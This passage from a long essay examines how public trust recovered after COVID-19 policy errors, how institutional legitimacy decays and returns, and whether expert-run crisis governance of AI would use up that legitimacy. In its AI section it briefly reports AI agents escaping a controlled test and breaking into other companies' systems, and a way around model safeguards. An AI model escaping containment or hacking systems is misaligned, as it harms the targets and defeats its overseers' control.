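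Slow recovery of trust is weak evidence of cynicism, because even a perfectly rational public might take a long time to forgive an error. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her health agency is careful and gets nine in ten new questions right, and a 20 per cent chance that it is careless and gets six in ten right. After one wrong answer, she should put the chance that it is careful at 50 per cent. The agency then has to be right four times in a row before she is at least as confident as she was at the start.

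### Five disputed pieces of advice

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, but that health workers needed them. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings five weeks later.

Asking people to leave medical masks for nurses was reasonable, since hospitals were running short and flu trials had found little clear benefit from wearing masks in public. Officials were wrong to give so little weight to early reports that people without symptoms were infecting others, because those reports undermined the advice that only the sick should wear masks. The claim that masks didn't work was misleading, because weak evidence of a benefit doesn't show that there is none, and the shortage was a separate reason for the advice.

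On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted as a "fact" that COVID-19 was not airborne. Early on, it was reasonable to suspect that the virus spread mainly through larger droplets at close range, but misleading to present this as settled. The WHO's position became an error as evidence accumulated. In May the CDC reported that 53 of the 61 people at a choir rehearsal in Washington state had fallen ill afterwards. In July, 239 scientists supported an appeal to recognise airborne spread, but the WHO did not clearly do so on its website until 2021.

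British hospital guidance had the same flaw. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says future guidance should treat every plausible route of transmission as possible until there is enough evidence to rule it out. This flaw may have been the most harmful of the five mistakes, because it delayed attention to ventilation and better masks.

Closing schools in March 2020 was a reasonable precaution against a new virus, since children spread flu easily. But the BBC's *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears* reports that the British government only began planning for it the day before the decision. CRAE's *Children in the Covid Inquiry Module 2 report* adds that ministers closed schools without formally assessing how this would affect children.

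The case for long closures soon weakened. Denmark reopened its primary schools in April 2020 without a clear surge in infections, and in June the American Academy of Pediatrics urged schools to make in-person teaching their goal. Many American districts were still teaching online in the spring of 2021. Between 2020 and 2022, nine-year-olds' scores in a national maths test fell by 7 points, the first drop since the 1970s. Scores also fell where schools had reopened early, so closures explain only part of the drop.

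Keeping schools closed for so long was probably an error in many places, but it is a poor reason to distrust scientists as a group. Local school boards and governors made most of these decisions, and some medical experts opposed them. Claims that science alone had settled the question were misleading. When New York City closed its schools in November 2020, its restaurants could still serve customers indoors.

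**Vaccines and transmission.** The first vaccine trials tested whether people fell ill and were not designed to measure whether vaccinated people infected others. In March 2021 a CDC study of about 4,000 health care and other essential workers found that full vaccination was 90 per cent effective against infection, so it was reasonable to say that vaccines greatly reduced spread.

The CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, went further that month, saying on television that the data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". This was misleading even before the Delta variant weakened protection, because a vaccine that is 90 per cent effective still allows one in ten of the infections that would have occurred without it. The agency corrected the statement within days. In July, President Biden said that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19, while an outbreak in Massachusetts was infecting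 hundreds of them. The CDC had also stopped tracking milder infections among vaccinated people in May. This was an error because it needed those figures to notice when protection was weakening.

**A laboratory origin.** In February 2020 most virologists thought the COVID-19 virus had spread to humans from animals, as SARS had. That view was reasonable and may well be right. But 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Dismissing the idea of a laboratory accident was an error, because nobody had enough evidence to rule it out.

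The letter was also misleading about its signatories' impartiality. They declared no competing interests, although the organiser ran a body that had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure in June 2021. Four years later, a WHO advisory group said the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but the group couldn't exclude a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared the data it requested.

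### "Too little, too late"

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) sums up the British response as "too little, too late". The government introduced voluntary measures on 16 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. She thought it might have been shorter, or even unnecessary, if the government had introduced restrictions sooner.

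According to the inquiry's executive summary, modelling had "established" that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording overstated the certainty of the estimate. The regulator had also confirmed with the modeller Neil Ferguson that his calculation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures forward by a week. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the deaths prevented by bringing the whole response forward, and an earlier lockdown alone would have prevented fewer.

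In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that the word "established" was too definite. But he stood by the finding on timing, which was based on the model and the rest of the evidence.

UnHerd (2025) rejects the estimate altogether, citing a review that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. That average covers lockdowns that began at different stages of an outbreak, so it is weak evidence about the effect of one extra week while infections were doubling every few days.

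Ministers and advisers share the blame for the delay. The BBC reports that key advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, quotes the modeller John Edmunds, who said his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because it didn't know whether they were politically acceptable. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the inquiry never asked why mistaken scientific assumptions went unchallenged. Heneghan had presented a dissenting view to Johnson in September 2020.

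### Who was "following the science"?

Ministers used a version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett found that this obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions, which also depended on economic and political considerations. Johnson told her that he had seen the limits of the phrase after talking to Chris Whitty on 28 February, but the government kept using it for weeks.

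The phrase also implied a single scientific view. SAGE, the main scientific advisory group, recorded a consensus in its minutes but left out minority opinions, and only occasionally said how confident its members were. The government did not publish the minutes until 29 May, so for the first two months of lockdown the public couldn't check what "the science" was. It never published the economic advice in the same way, which made the scientists look more influential than they were.

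Scientists sometimes took the blame for how politicians had used their work. In the autumn of 2020, ministers justified a second lockdown partly with worst-case scenarios, which describe what could happen if nobody acts. When these did not come true, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers as though the scenarios had been predictions. People who lost trust in the modellers for this reason were reacting to a real failure, but ministers were responsible for it.

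Ministers were also responsible for the plan, later dropped, to make vaccination compulsory for NHS staff in England. Boucher's *Covid-19 inquiry latest* reports the inquiry's finding that these were "political decisions which were not led by clinical advice" and probably made some groups more hesitant about vaccines.

### *In Covid's Wake*

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, criticises the American response for the opposite reason. It argues that governments abandoned their own pandemic plans and imposed severe restrictions without good evidence that these would work. In PBS's *Authors of 'In Covid's Wake' on their criticism*, the two describe policymakers' choice as "uncertain benefits, but certain costs". Macedo adds that those plans had warned that officials would be tempted to impose strict measures to show they were in charge.

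A favourable review from the Cato Institute agrees that, before 2020, experts doubted such measures were worthwhile, mainly because of the harm to health, jobs and children. The book also argues that a "laptop class" of people who could work from home made policies whose burdens fell on others, and that health officials treated reasonable dissent as dangerous.

The weakest part of Macedo and Lee's book is probably its claim that restrictions saved few lives. They compare American states and find that, before vaccines arrived, those with stricter measures did not have clearly lower death rates. But strict rules were often a response to a severe outbreak, a problem that also weakens the Corona Commission's comparison of countries. A critic's letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly, *Politics, Policy, and Public Health*, accepts the book's account of political failure but calls its review of the science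 "seriously flawed". The letter argues that control measures, generally short of lockdowns, saved lives, and that the United States could have avoided 300,000 deaths before vaccines became widely available.

Other critics object to whom the book blames. Parmet (2026), in *Reflections and Revisionism*, notes that Macedo and Lee define the laptop class broadly but focus on public health experts, academics and progressives. Weitz, in *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid*, places the book among accounts that play down the virus and help those who want to dismantle public health institutions. That may describe how some people use the book, but it doesn't show whether officials weighed the downsides properly.

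Hallett partly agrees with Macedo and Lee on that question. She rejects the claim that the lockdown of March 2020 was wrong, but finds that none of the four UK governments had looked hard enough at the harm it would do, especially to children and vulnerable people. One citizen might therefore distrust the government because it acted too late and another because it closed schools for too long, but a survey would record the same answer from both.

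### Did trust follow performance?

Over the long run, trust seems to reflect how well a country is governed, provided people can find out. Norris compared surveys of trust in government from around 80 societies with expert ratings of corruption, effectiveness and the rule of law. Better government went with more trust in countries with free media, but she found no such link in the others. Because these are comparisons between countries, they don't show whether people react to particular mistakes.

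In the United States, the drop in trust only loosely matches the timing of the pandemic errors. In Pew's surveys, strong confidence in scientists held steady between April and November 2020, although the reversal on masks and the main dispute over airborne spread came in those months. It had dropped by December 2021. The drop could be a reaction to exaggerated claims about vaccines, but a new president took office and vaccine mandates began in the same year.

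Evidence is mixed on whether people blamed the right institution. In Sweden, the Public Health Agency lost trust but the health service's advice line did not. In the United States, Roy Perlis and colleagues (2024) found that the share of adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5 per cent in April 2020 to 40.1 per cent in January 2024. Most doctors had no role in national mask advice or the decision to close schools. Patients may have had other complaints, such as bans on hospital visits, but a fall this large suggests that distrust spread well beyond the bodies that had erred.

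Trust has also been slow to recover. After the Bank of England misjudged inflation in 2021, satisfaction with it was still far below its earlier average when inflation had returned to target. This is compatible with a cautious public that wants to see several good years before trusting the Bank again.

The gap in trust between Republicans and Democrats is harder to explain by how well experts performed. Strong confidence in scientists halved among Republicans but returned to its pre-pandemic level among Democrats, though both were judging the same scientists. Some of the gap may reflect values, since people who care more about keeping businesses open have more reason to be angry about closures. But Republican-led states generally reopened sooner, so many Republicans had lived under milder restrictions than Democrats had.

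Party loyalty can also outweigh a public record when people decide whom to trust. Norris notes that a majority of Republicans called Donald Trump honest and trustworthy in Gallup polls, although fact-checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims during his first term. Similarly, Democrats' steady confidence in scientists doesn't prove that they judged the pandemic response more accurately than Republicans did. Some may have overlooked real errors because the critics were Republicans.

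### Does admitting doubt or error cost trust?

Officials often avoid admitting uncertainty because they fear losing credibility. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether disclosing uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure alone, while others also read how uncertain it was. Disclosing the uncertainty lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly, and mostly when it was put in words. Giving a numerical range reduced trust little or not at all.

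Sounding certain may be riskier if the facts later change. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults either a confident or a more cautious announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, followed by less favourable news about how well it worked. People who read the cautious version were less put off by the news. In experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) found that playing down the uncertainty of pandemic forecasts could raise support at first, but a later reversal could cancel the gain or reduce trust in science.

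Unlike admitting doubt, admitting a mistake gives people a reason to question the speaker's competence. In experiments by Friederike Hendriks and colleagues (2016), people who read a scientist's blog post thought him less expert if they then learned of a flaw in the research. They thought him more honest if he had pointed out the flaw himself than if another scientist had. An agency that corrects itself early may therefore look less capable but more honest, which is valuable if the public would have discovered the mistake anyway.

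These experiments mostly measured how people reacted within minutes to a single statement that political opponents did not repeat. If a health secretary had admitted in 2021 that schools had stayed closed too long, opponents would have used the admission in campaign advertisements for years.

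## Is legitimacy a stock that emergencies use up?

How much a mistake harms an institution depends on how long people hold the mistake against it. Easton compared diffuse support to a reservoir. The image of each emergency draining that reservoir and leaving less for the next conflates at least three ideas, which have very different implications for a government that may soon have to ask for another sacrifice.

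### Stock, set point or muscle

Legitimacy may be a limited stock of public goodwill towards an authority, and whatever is lost in a crisis is never regained. Or people may have a set point, a usual level of trust that they return to after the crisis. Legitimacy could also work like a muscle, so that handling an emergency well strengthens it.

One line of arithmetic covers both the stock and the set point. Suppose that each year the gap between people's current trust and their usual level shrinks by a fraction r:

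gap after t years = initial loss × (1 − r)ᵗ

If r is zero, the loss is permanent and legitimacy is a stock. The table shows what remains of a 10-point loss for three values of r.

| r | Points still missing after 2 years | Points still missing after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Less than 0.1 |

Slow recovery can do almost as much damage as no recovery. If a crisis every ten years adds 10 points to the gap and r is 0.05, the gap reaches 16 points after the second crisis and nearly 20 after the third. If r is 0.5, the gap never gets much above 10.

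The muscle idea needs something extra, because the usual level itself has to rise after a success and presumably fall after a failure.

A panel survey could distinguish these models. If losses are permanent, people's answers will drift further from where they started as events accumulate. If people have a set point, the distance will stop growing after a while. If legitimacy works like a muscle, people who saw their government handle an emergency well should end up with more trust than they had before, and perhaps lose less of it in the next crisis. Testing that last prediction would require a panel that covers two emergencies.

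The strictest version of the stock model, in which using emergency powers reduces support even when people approve of how a government uses them, looks doubtful on the early evidence. If merely asking for sacrifices used up goodwill, trust in governments should have fallen when the lockdowns of 2020 began, but in many countries it rose. Fear of the virus may have hidden some loss of support.

### Do people return to their usual level?

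Devine and Valgarðsson (2023) examined six panels from the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, covering periods between 1965 and 2020. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1. In the Netherlands, people's trust in politicians differed from their first answer by 0.11 on average after 13 months, and by 0.15 after 12 years. In Britain, the average difference was 0.14 after four months and 0.17 after more than six years, a period that included the Brexit referendum.

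This fits a set point much better than a stock. If every change were permanent and unrelated to the one before, the typical difference would grow with the square root of time, and the Dutch figure would have reached about 0.37 after 12 years. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because part of the early difference probably comes from people picking a neighbouring number on the scale without changing their minds.

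Political events affected trust only briefly. Dutch voters' trust in politicians fell by about one point on an 11-point scale when their preferred party left the government after an election. The gap between supporters of winning and losing parties closed after about a year, so r must have been high. Personal setbacks had surprisingly little effect. In Britain, people who became unemployed were only about 5 per cent less trusting afterwards.

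Kelly, Tilley and Oskarsson offer a partial explanation, that people's trust depends on inherited dispositions and early life. But people also differ in how steady their trust is, so any single value of r is at best an average. *Stable or variable distrust?* (2026) uses 15 waves of the Dutch panel to separate a person's level of trust from how much it varies over the years.

These panels can't rule out a lasting loss after a major crisis. An election defeat, unlike such a crisis, is routine, and voters know they will get another chance. The average size of individual changes can also hide small changes that everyone shares. If every Swiss respondent had permanently lost half a point out of ten after 2008, that would have been a serious loss for the country, but most respondents would still have looked stable, since the average change over 19 years was 1.5 points.

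### How averages fall when individuals are stable

Valgarðsson and colleagues (2025) found a decline of this kind when they combined 3,377 survey results from 143 countries. In democracies, trust in parliament fell by about 8 percentage points between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose by about 12 points and trust in the civil service by about 5. So whatever is reducing trust in elected institutions does not affect all parts of the state equally.

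Average trust can fall while each person's trust stays stable if young adults start out with less trust than the older people who die. But if about 1.5 per cent of adults die each year and the same number turn 18, the newcomers would have to trust parliament about 19 points less than the people they replace to produce the whole decline. It seems more likely that some adults' usual level of trust also fell.

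*The recession generation?* tested whether people who came of age around the 2008 crisis had less trust than those born earlier or later, after accounting for age and survey year. It covered Greece, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, all of which the crisis hit hard. The expected pattern appeared in only three of ten combinations of country and survey. Those born later were still very young in the latest data, so a clearer answer may come with time.

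A national average can also hide two groups that recover at different speeds. In *When Trust Becomes a Luxury*, Jansen (2023) found that political trust had apparently rebounded in the countries worst hit by the euro crisis, but people with low incomes and little education still trusted the European Parliament less than they had before the crisis. If half the population fully recovers from a 10-point loss of trust and the other half doesn't recover at all, the average is still down 5 points, which looks as if everyone is slowly recovering. A government that relied on this average might expect cooperation from people whose trust had not recovered.

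### The Supreme Court after 2022

The US Supreme Court is the best-studied unelected institution that has to make unpopular decisions. James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira argue that Americans learn loyalty to the Court early in life, and that its robes, rituals and marble building strengthen this loyalty whenever people pay attention to the Court. Even an unpopular ruling may therefore remind people why they respect it. This theory, known as positivity bias, resembles the muscle model, except that the Court gains from being seen at work rather than from getting the decision right.

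Its most striking example is *Bush v. Gore*, the December 2000 ruling that ended the Florida recount and settled the presidential election in favour of George W. Bush. Gibson said on a University of Virginia School of Law podcast that five or six studies had found that the ruling increased the Court's legitimacy, even among Democrats. He remembered television coverage that made the Florida dispute look chaotic and the Supreme Court look solemn.

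The theory fit the evidence much less well in June 2022, when the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, compared five surveys that each asked three questions about support for the Court as an institution. The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave no supportive answers.

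| July 2020 | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5 | 31.4 | 25.5 | 45.0 | 40.7 |

If the average of the first three surveys is taken as the usual level, the gap shrank from about 15.5 to 11 points in seven months, which would make r about 0.4 a year. But Gibson could not distinguish the change in average support between the last two surveys from chance, so the data are also compatible with no recovery. He also interviewed different people each time, so it is impossible to tell whether the people who had withdrawn their support were giving it again.

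Gibson tested a possible reason for recovery, which other researchers call values-based regeneration. The idea is that people who believe in the rule of law may be angry about a ruling for a while, but eventually support the Court again because of that belief. In 2023, belief in the rule of law was the strongest predictor of support. But these people may have supported the Court all along, so this is weak evidence that lost support was returning.

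Later polls disagree about whether the Court has recovered. AP-NORC's *Confidence in the Supreme Court is increasing* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of adults had at least some confidence in it in July 2025, up from 56 per cent just after *Dobbs*. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Most Americans support checks on presidential power* (2025) reports that trust fell from 68 per cent in 2019 to 41 per cent in March 2025, and was still falling. The polls have different baselines, and AP-NORC's was taken when confidence had just fallen sharply. Annenberg also asks whether the Court acts in the interests of "people like you", so someone who respects the Court but whose side keeps losing cases there may say no.

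The recovery AP-NORC found came mainly from one side of politics. PBS News' *Republicans and independents have warmed on Supreme Court since 2022 abortion ruling* (2025) reports that concern about the Court's power was meanwhile rising, mostly among Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Politicians in robes* (2024) describes 18 national surveys since 2005 in which the present partisan split is an anomaly. By July 2026, 74 per cent of Republicans but 22 per cent of Democrats approved of the Court's work, according to Marquette University (2026).

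Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026) reports that favourable opinion of the Court was still only 45 per cent four years after *Dobbs*, compared with 65 per cent in April 2021. This could mean that r is close to zero. But the Court has made other divisive rulings since *Dobbs*, including one in 2024 that gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution, and repeated losses of support can hide a quick recovery from each one.

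### Do losses pass from one institution to another?

If the whole state shared a single stock of legitimacy, a health agency's failure could reduce the legitimacy of a central bank that had done nothing wrong. The British expenses scandal of 2009 allows a test of a similar idea. That May, the *Daily Telegraph* began publishing claims that members of Parliament (MPs) had made for second homes and household goods. MPs from all the major parties were involved, but some much more than others.

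Kelly and Tilley, in *Misconduct by Voters' Own Representatives Does Not Affect Voters' Generalized Political Trust*, matched 16,429 survey respondents with their MPs' records. They measured how much each MP was told to repay after an official review and how heavily the media covered the case. This is better than asking people whether their MP was involved in misconduct, because cynical voters are more likely to assume so. Earlier research by Shaun Bowler and Jeffrey Karp, which did find that distrust spread, relied on such perceptions.

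Voters noticed what their own MP had done. Constituents of Peter Viggers, notorious for trying to claim a floating duck house on expenses, were much more likely to think their MP was implicated than constituents of the more frugal Ann Widdecombe. Approval of the most heavily implicated MPs was about 0.10 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than approval of the least implicated. But their constituents had no less trust in Parliament or politicians, and were no less satisfied with democracy. The largest effect on these attitudes compatible with the data was only 0.007 for a typical difference in media coverage.

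Because Kelly and Tilley compared constituencies, their main analysis would miss any loss of trust that was equal across the country. Such a loss was possible because voters could read about other MPs' expenses as well as their own MP's. The share of people who trusted British governments most of the time fell by 13 points between 2007 and 2009, though the financial crisis came in the same period. In a separate panel, satisfaction with democracy barely changed between 2008 and 2009.

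Kelly and Tilley suggest that voters may not have blamed the whole system because they expected they could vote their own MP out. If so, distrust might spread more easily from an expert agency, whose officials nobody can vote out. None of the studies here, including theirs, tested this.

In surveys, people who distrust one institution usually distrust others too. This shows that some people are more trusting than others in general, but not that a loss of trust in one institution spreads to others. To find out whether losses spread, researchers have to check whether trust in different institutions changes together. Valgarðsson and colleagues did this for countries over time and found that changes in trust in parliament, government and political parties were closely linked, with correlations of at least 0.81. The correlations between these changes and changes in trust in the police were only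 0.11 to 0.17, with the civil service and the courts in between.

Distrust therefore seems to spread easily among elected bodies but much less easily to the police. Americans also distinguish between courts, trusting the judiciary as a whole more than the Supreme Court (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2024). But this separation may not last, because The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world* reports that trust in the legal system has recently begun to fall in the United States too.

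Evidence on expert bodies is thinner and contradictory. Distrust seems to have spread to ordinary doctors in the United States but not to the health advice line in Sweden. No study here tests whether a health agency's failure affects trust in a central bank. Trust in a new regulator is even harder to predict, because people have no record to judge it by. They would probably rely on their opinion of the government that created it or of experts they already know, so it could inherit distrust that an established body would avoid.

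### Which model fits which institution?

Trust in elected governments is best described as having a set point, a usual level to which it returns quickly after ordinary gains and losses, as it did after the rally of 2020. But the usual level can decline, as it did in many democracies between 1990 and 2019. A government that loses trust in one emergency may therefore regain it before the next, yet still enter that next emergency with less trust than its predecessors had twenty years earlier.

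Trust in central banks recovers more slowly. Net trust in the ECB fell by about 45 points from its early level and regained roughly half of that over about ten years, which implies an r of about 0.06. No constant r fits the Bank of England's ratings. In August 2023, net satisfaction was 45 points below its 2009 to 2021 average. The gap shrank to 20 points within a year, then widened to 26 by May 2026. Part of the public seems to have forgiven the Bank as soon as inflation fell, while the rest either stayed angry or found new reasons for anger when energy prices rose.

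The Supreme Court's legitimacy currently looks most like a stock, at least among Democrats, but four years is too short to tell a permanent loss from a slow recovery. The Court also provides the clearest evidence for the muscle model, in *Bush v. Gore*, so the same institution has fitted different models at different times. Trust in parliament has risen over the long run in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. This might be because handling difficulties well builds support, or equally because these countries are well governed when nothing is going wrong.

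Most of this evidence concerns trust or approval rather than legitimacy. Gibson's questions about the Supreme Court come closest to measuring legitimacy, but he did not survey the same people repeatedly. A proper test would ask the same people, before and after two separate emergencies, whether a health agency or central bank should have the power it used.

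## Would expert-run AI governance in crisis mode cost legitimacy needed later?

A government can recover from one badly handled emergency if lost support returns within a year or two, but if that takes ten years, a second emergency may arrive first. In artificial intelligence (AI), the second emergency could come within months.

The worry is that AI systems will improve so quickly that governments face sudden dangers and let a few specialists decide what to do, sometimes within days. Some of these decisions would look arbitrary or turn out to be wrong, making people less willing to accept the next ones. The government would then lack support a few years later, when it needs much more from the public, perhaps new taxes to support people who have lost their jobs to AI, limits on what anyone may do with AI at home, or a treaty that holds back the country's own companies.

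### Where the argument comes from

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what would happen if AI sped up research so much that a century of progress took ten years. They doubt that institutions designed for slower change could cope. They also think some work has to start early, because treaties take years to negotiate and early rules tend to last. Rules that a few people write in a hurry could therefore apply for much longer than anyone intended. Their argument is about time and competence, and the claim that hurried decisions also lose public support is separate from it.

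Other writers worry more about government power. The Institute for Law & AI argues that AI could expand what a president can do in practice, including with emergency powers, and that nobody can properly oversee systems that act within milliseconds. New Humanist's *he who fights monsters and ai* warns that fear of AI could lead democracies to suspend freedoms, even if the fear proves mistaken.

Senator Ruben Gallego has said of AI that the way Congress is set up "cannot match the speed of it". The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* replies that such talk encourages defeatism, because AI systems are products that people design and legislators can regulate. The European Union's experience gives this view some support. Its legislators agreed rules for general-purpose AI models about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, although the European Commission could not enforce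 them for another two years.

On 12 June 2026, three days after a public release, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. It did not publish the order or state its legal basis, so outsiders could not judge whether the suspension was a sensible precaution.

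### Who decides at the end of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Anthropic reported break-ins by its own agents. *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax, but on 29 September he signed an accord with six companies.

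| Arrangement | Who decides | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, with auditors they hire | No stated penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force | Four officials who report to the president and his chief of staff | No stated powers |
| Outside evaluators in laboratories | The companies, after evaluators test their models | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Fines or removal of the model from the market |

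Under the accord, the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to prevent their systems from hacking others. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Since each company hires its own auditor, an auditor who finds too many problems might fear losing the contract.

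Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that he has cited finance as an example because regulators there worked out risk models with the industry. It is an awkward example. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the five largest investment banks under a voluntary scheme that let them use their own risk models. It ended the scheme in September 2008, after three of the five had failed or agreed to be sold.

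In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators may learn more than an auditor who visits occasionally, but access alone doesn't let them stop anything.

The European Commission's position is much stronger. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent scientific panel can alert it to dangers, and companies can challenge its fines in court. The Commission's officials are unelected, but legislators defined their powers before any emergency, much as Paul Tucker recommends for central banks.

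*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) proposes a scale for judging such arrangements, which rates accountability as "failing" if a body faces no consequences for breaking its commitments. The White House accord fails by that standard. It may gain some force later, because voluntary commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected to Congress in November will investigate the companies.

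Independent experts have little formal power over AI in the United States. Company executives and politicians make most of the decisions, so the worry about rule by experts applies more to a possible future there than to the present.

### Whom do people trust to govern AI?

Americans seem willing to give experts more power over AI. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the left-leaning polling project Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48 per cent, followed by a new federal agency with 33 per cent. AI companies got 21 per cent, and 17 per cent trusted none of the options.

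By contrast, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 poll, 28 per cent wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. The reported answers did not include independent experts, so some people may have chosen the industry because it was the only option with technical knowledge.

People are unlikely to have chosen it because they trust the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 24 per cent of adults had some or a lot of trust in those leaders, while 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. This distrust predates the incidents of 2026. In July 2023, 82 per cent of voters didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

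Trust in the government's handling of AI was also low before the summer of 2026. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found in May that two-thirds doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that in October 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so disapproval of Trump hasn't simply become trust in the other party.

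The evidence from other countries is older. Axios cites a KPMG study from early 2023 in which confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 45 per cent in Britain, 49 per cent in the United States and 86 per cent in China.

The break-ins seem to have changed how important Americans think AI is more than what they think of it.

| Percentage who... | Earlier | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
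| Put AI among the top five issues (Navigator) | 7 (December 2025) | 21 |
| Want more regulation (Navigator) | 60 (December 2025) | 66 |
| Think AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36 (August 2026) | 39 |
| Think AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | About 62 (August 2025) | 62 |

The last two rows come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The rise from 36 to 39 per cent could be due to chance in a poll of 1,277 people, and the August figure was collected after the first break-ins. The share who put AI among the top issues was only 11 per cent in August and nearly doubled by October. This suggests the public debate in September, when company leaders called for a slowdown, had at least as much influence as the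 hacking. But 61 per cent still named inflation and the cost of living in October, about three times as many as named AI.

### How far does the comparison with earlier crises hold?

A lockdown works only if millions of people follow it, whereas a rule about training the largest AI models binds perhaps a dozen companies, whose data centres are too big to hide easily. Even if most people hated the rule, those companies would have to obey it as long as courts and legislators upheld it. The weak relationship between trust and compliance during the pandemic therefore matters little for early AI measures. Public anger could still end those measures, because voters can elect people who will take the powers away, as some American states did after COVID-19.

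Later measures would need different kinds of cooperation. Limits on private use of AI would be most like a lockdown, because anyone with a suitable computer could break them at home. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate and the agreement of other governments. Redistribution would need a majority in the legislature and people willing to pay the taxes.

The worry is weakest for redistribution, since changes in trust barely affected Americans' support for it in Kyle Peyton's experiments. A translator who loses her job to AI may want the government to support her even if she distrusts the officials who regulate AI. But she might refuse to join a retraining scheme if those officials ran it.

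AI experts also differ from the scientists of 2020 in that many who know the most advanced models in detail work for the companies that build them, or depend on those companies for access. Far more Americans had confidence in scientists in April 2020 than now trust the leaders of AI companies. The survey questions differ, and an independent evaluator might get much better ratings than a chief executive. But an emergency body made up of company staff would probably have little goodwill to lose and would need to prove itself quickly.

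People can't easily see most of the harm AI emergencies might involve. The 2020 rally depended partly on a danger that people could follow in daily death counts. Few people could tell from their own lives that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 per cent of Americans see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, but general concern may not produce a rally. Job losses would be easier to see, and after 2008 they lowered trust in governments.

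AI decisions might also come faster than anyone can review them. The June order came three days after a release, but a court case can take months, as the challenge to England's first lockdown did. A company has the money for lawyers and a strong reason to sue. Members of the public who lose access to a model probably have neither, so courts may hear more about companies' losses than the public's.

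### A six-month halt, three ways

Suppose a test suggests that a model now in training could soon break into hospital and power company computers without human help. On the advice of a dozen evaluators, the US government stops all large training runs for six months. People can still use existing models, but investors lose money and builders stop work on some data centres. Public support then depends on what people see next.

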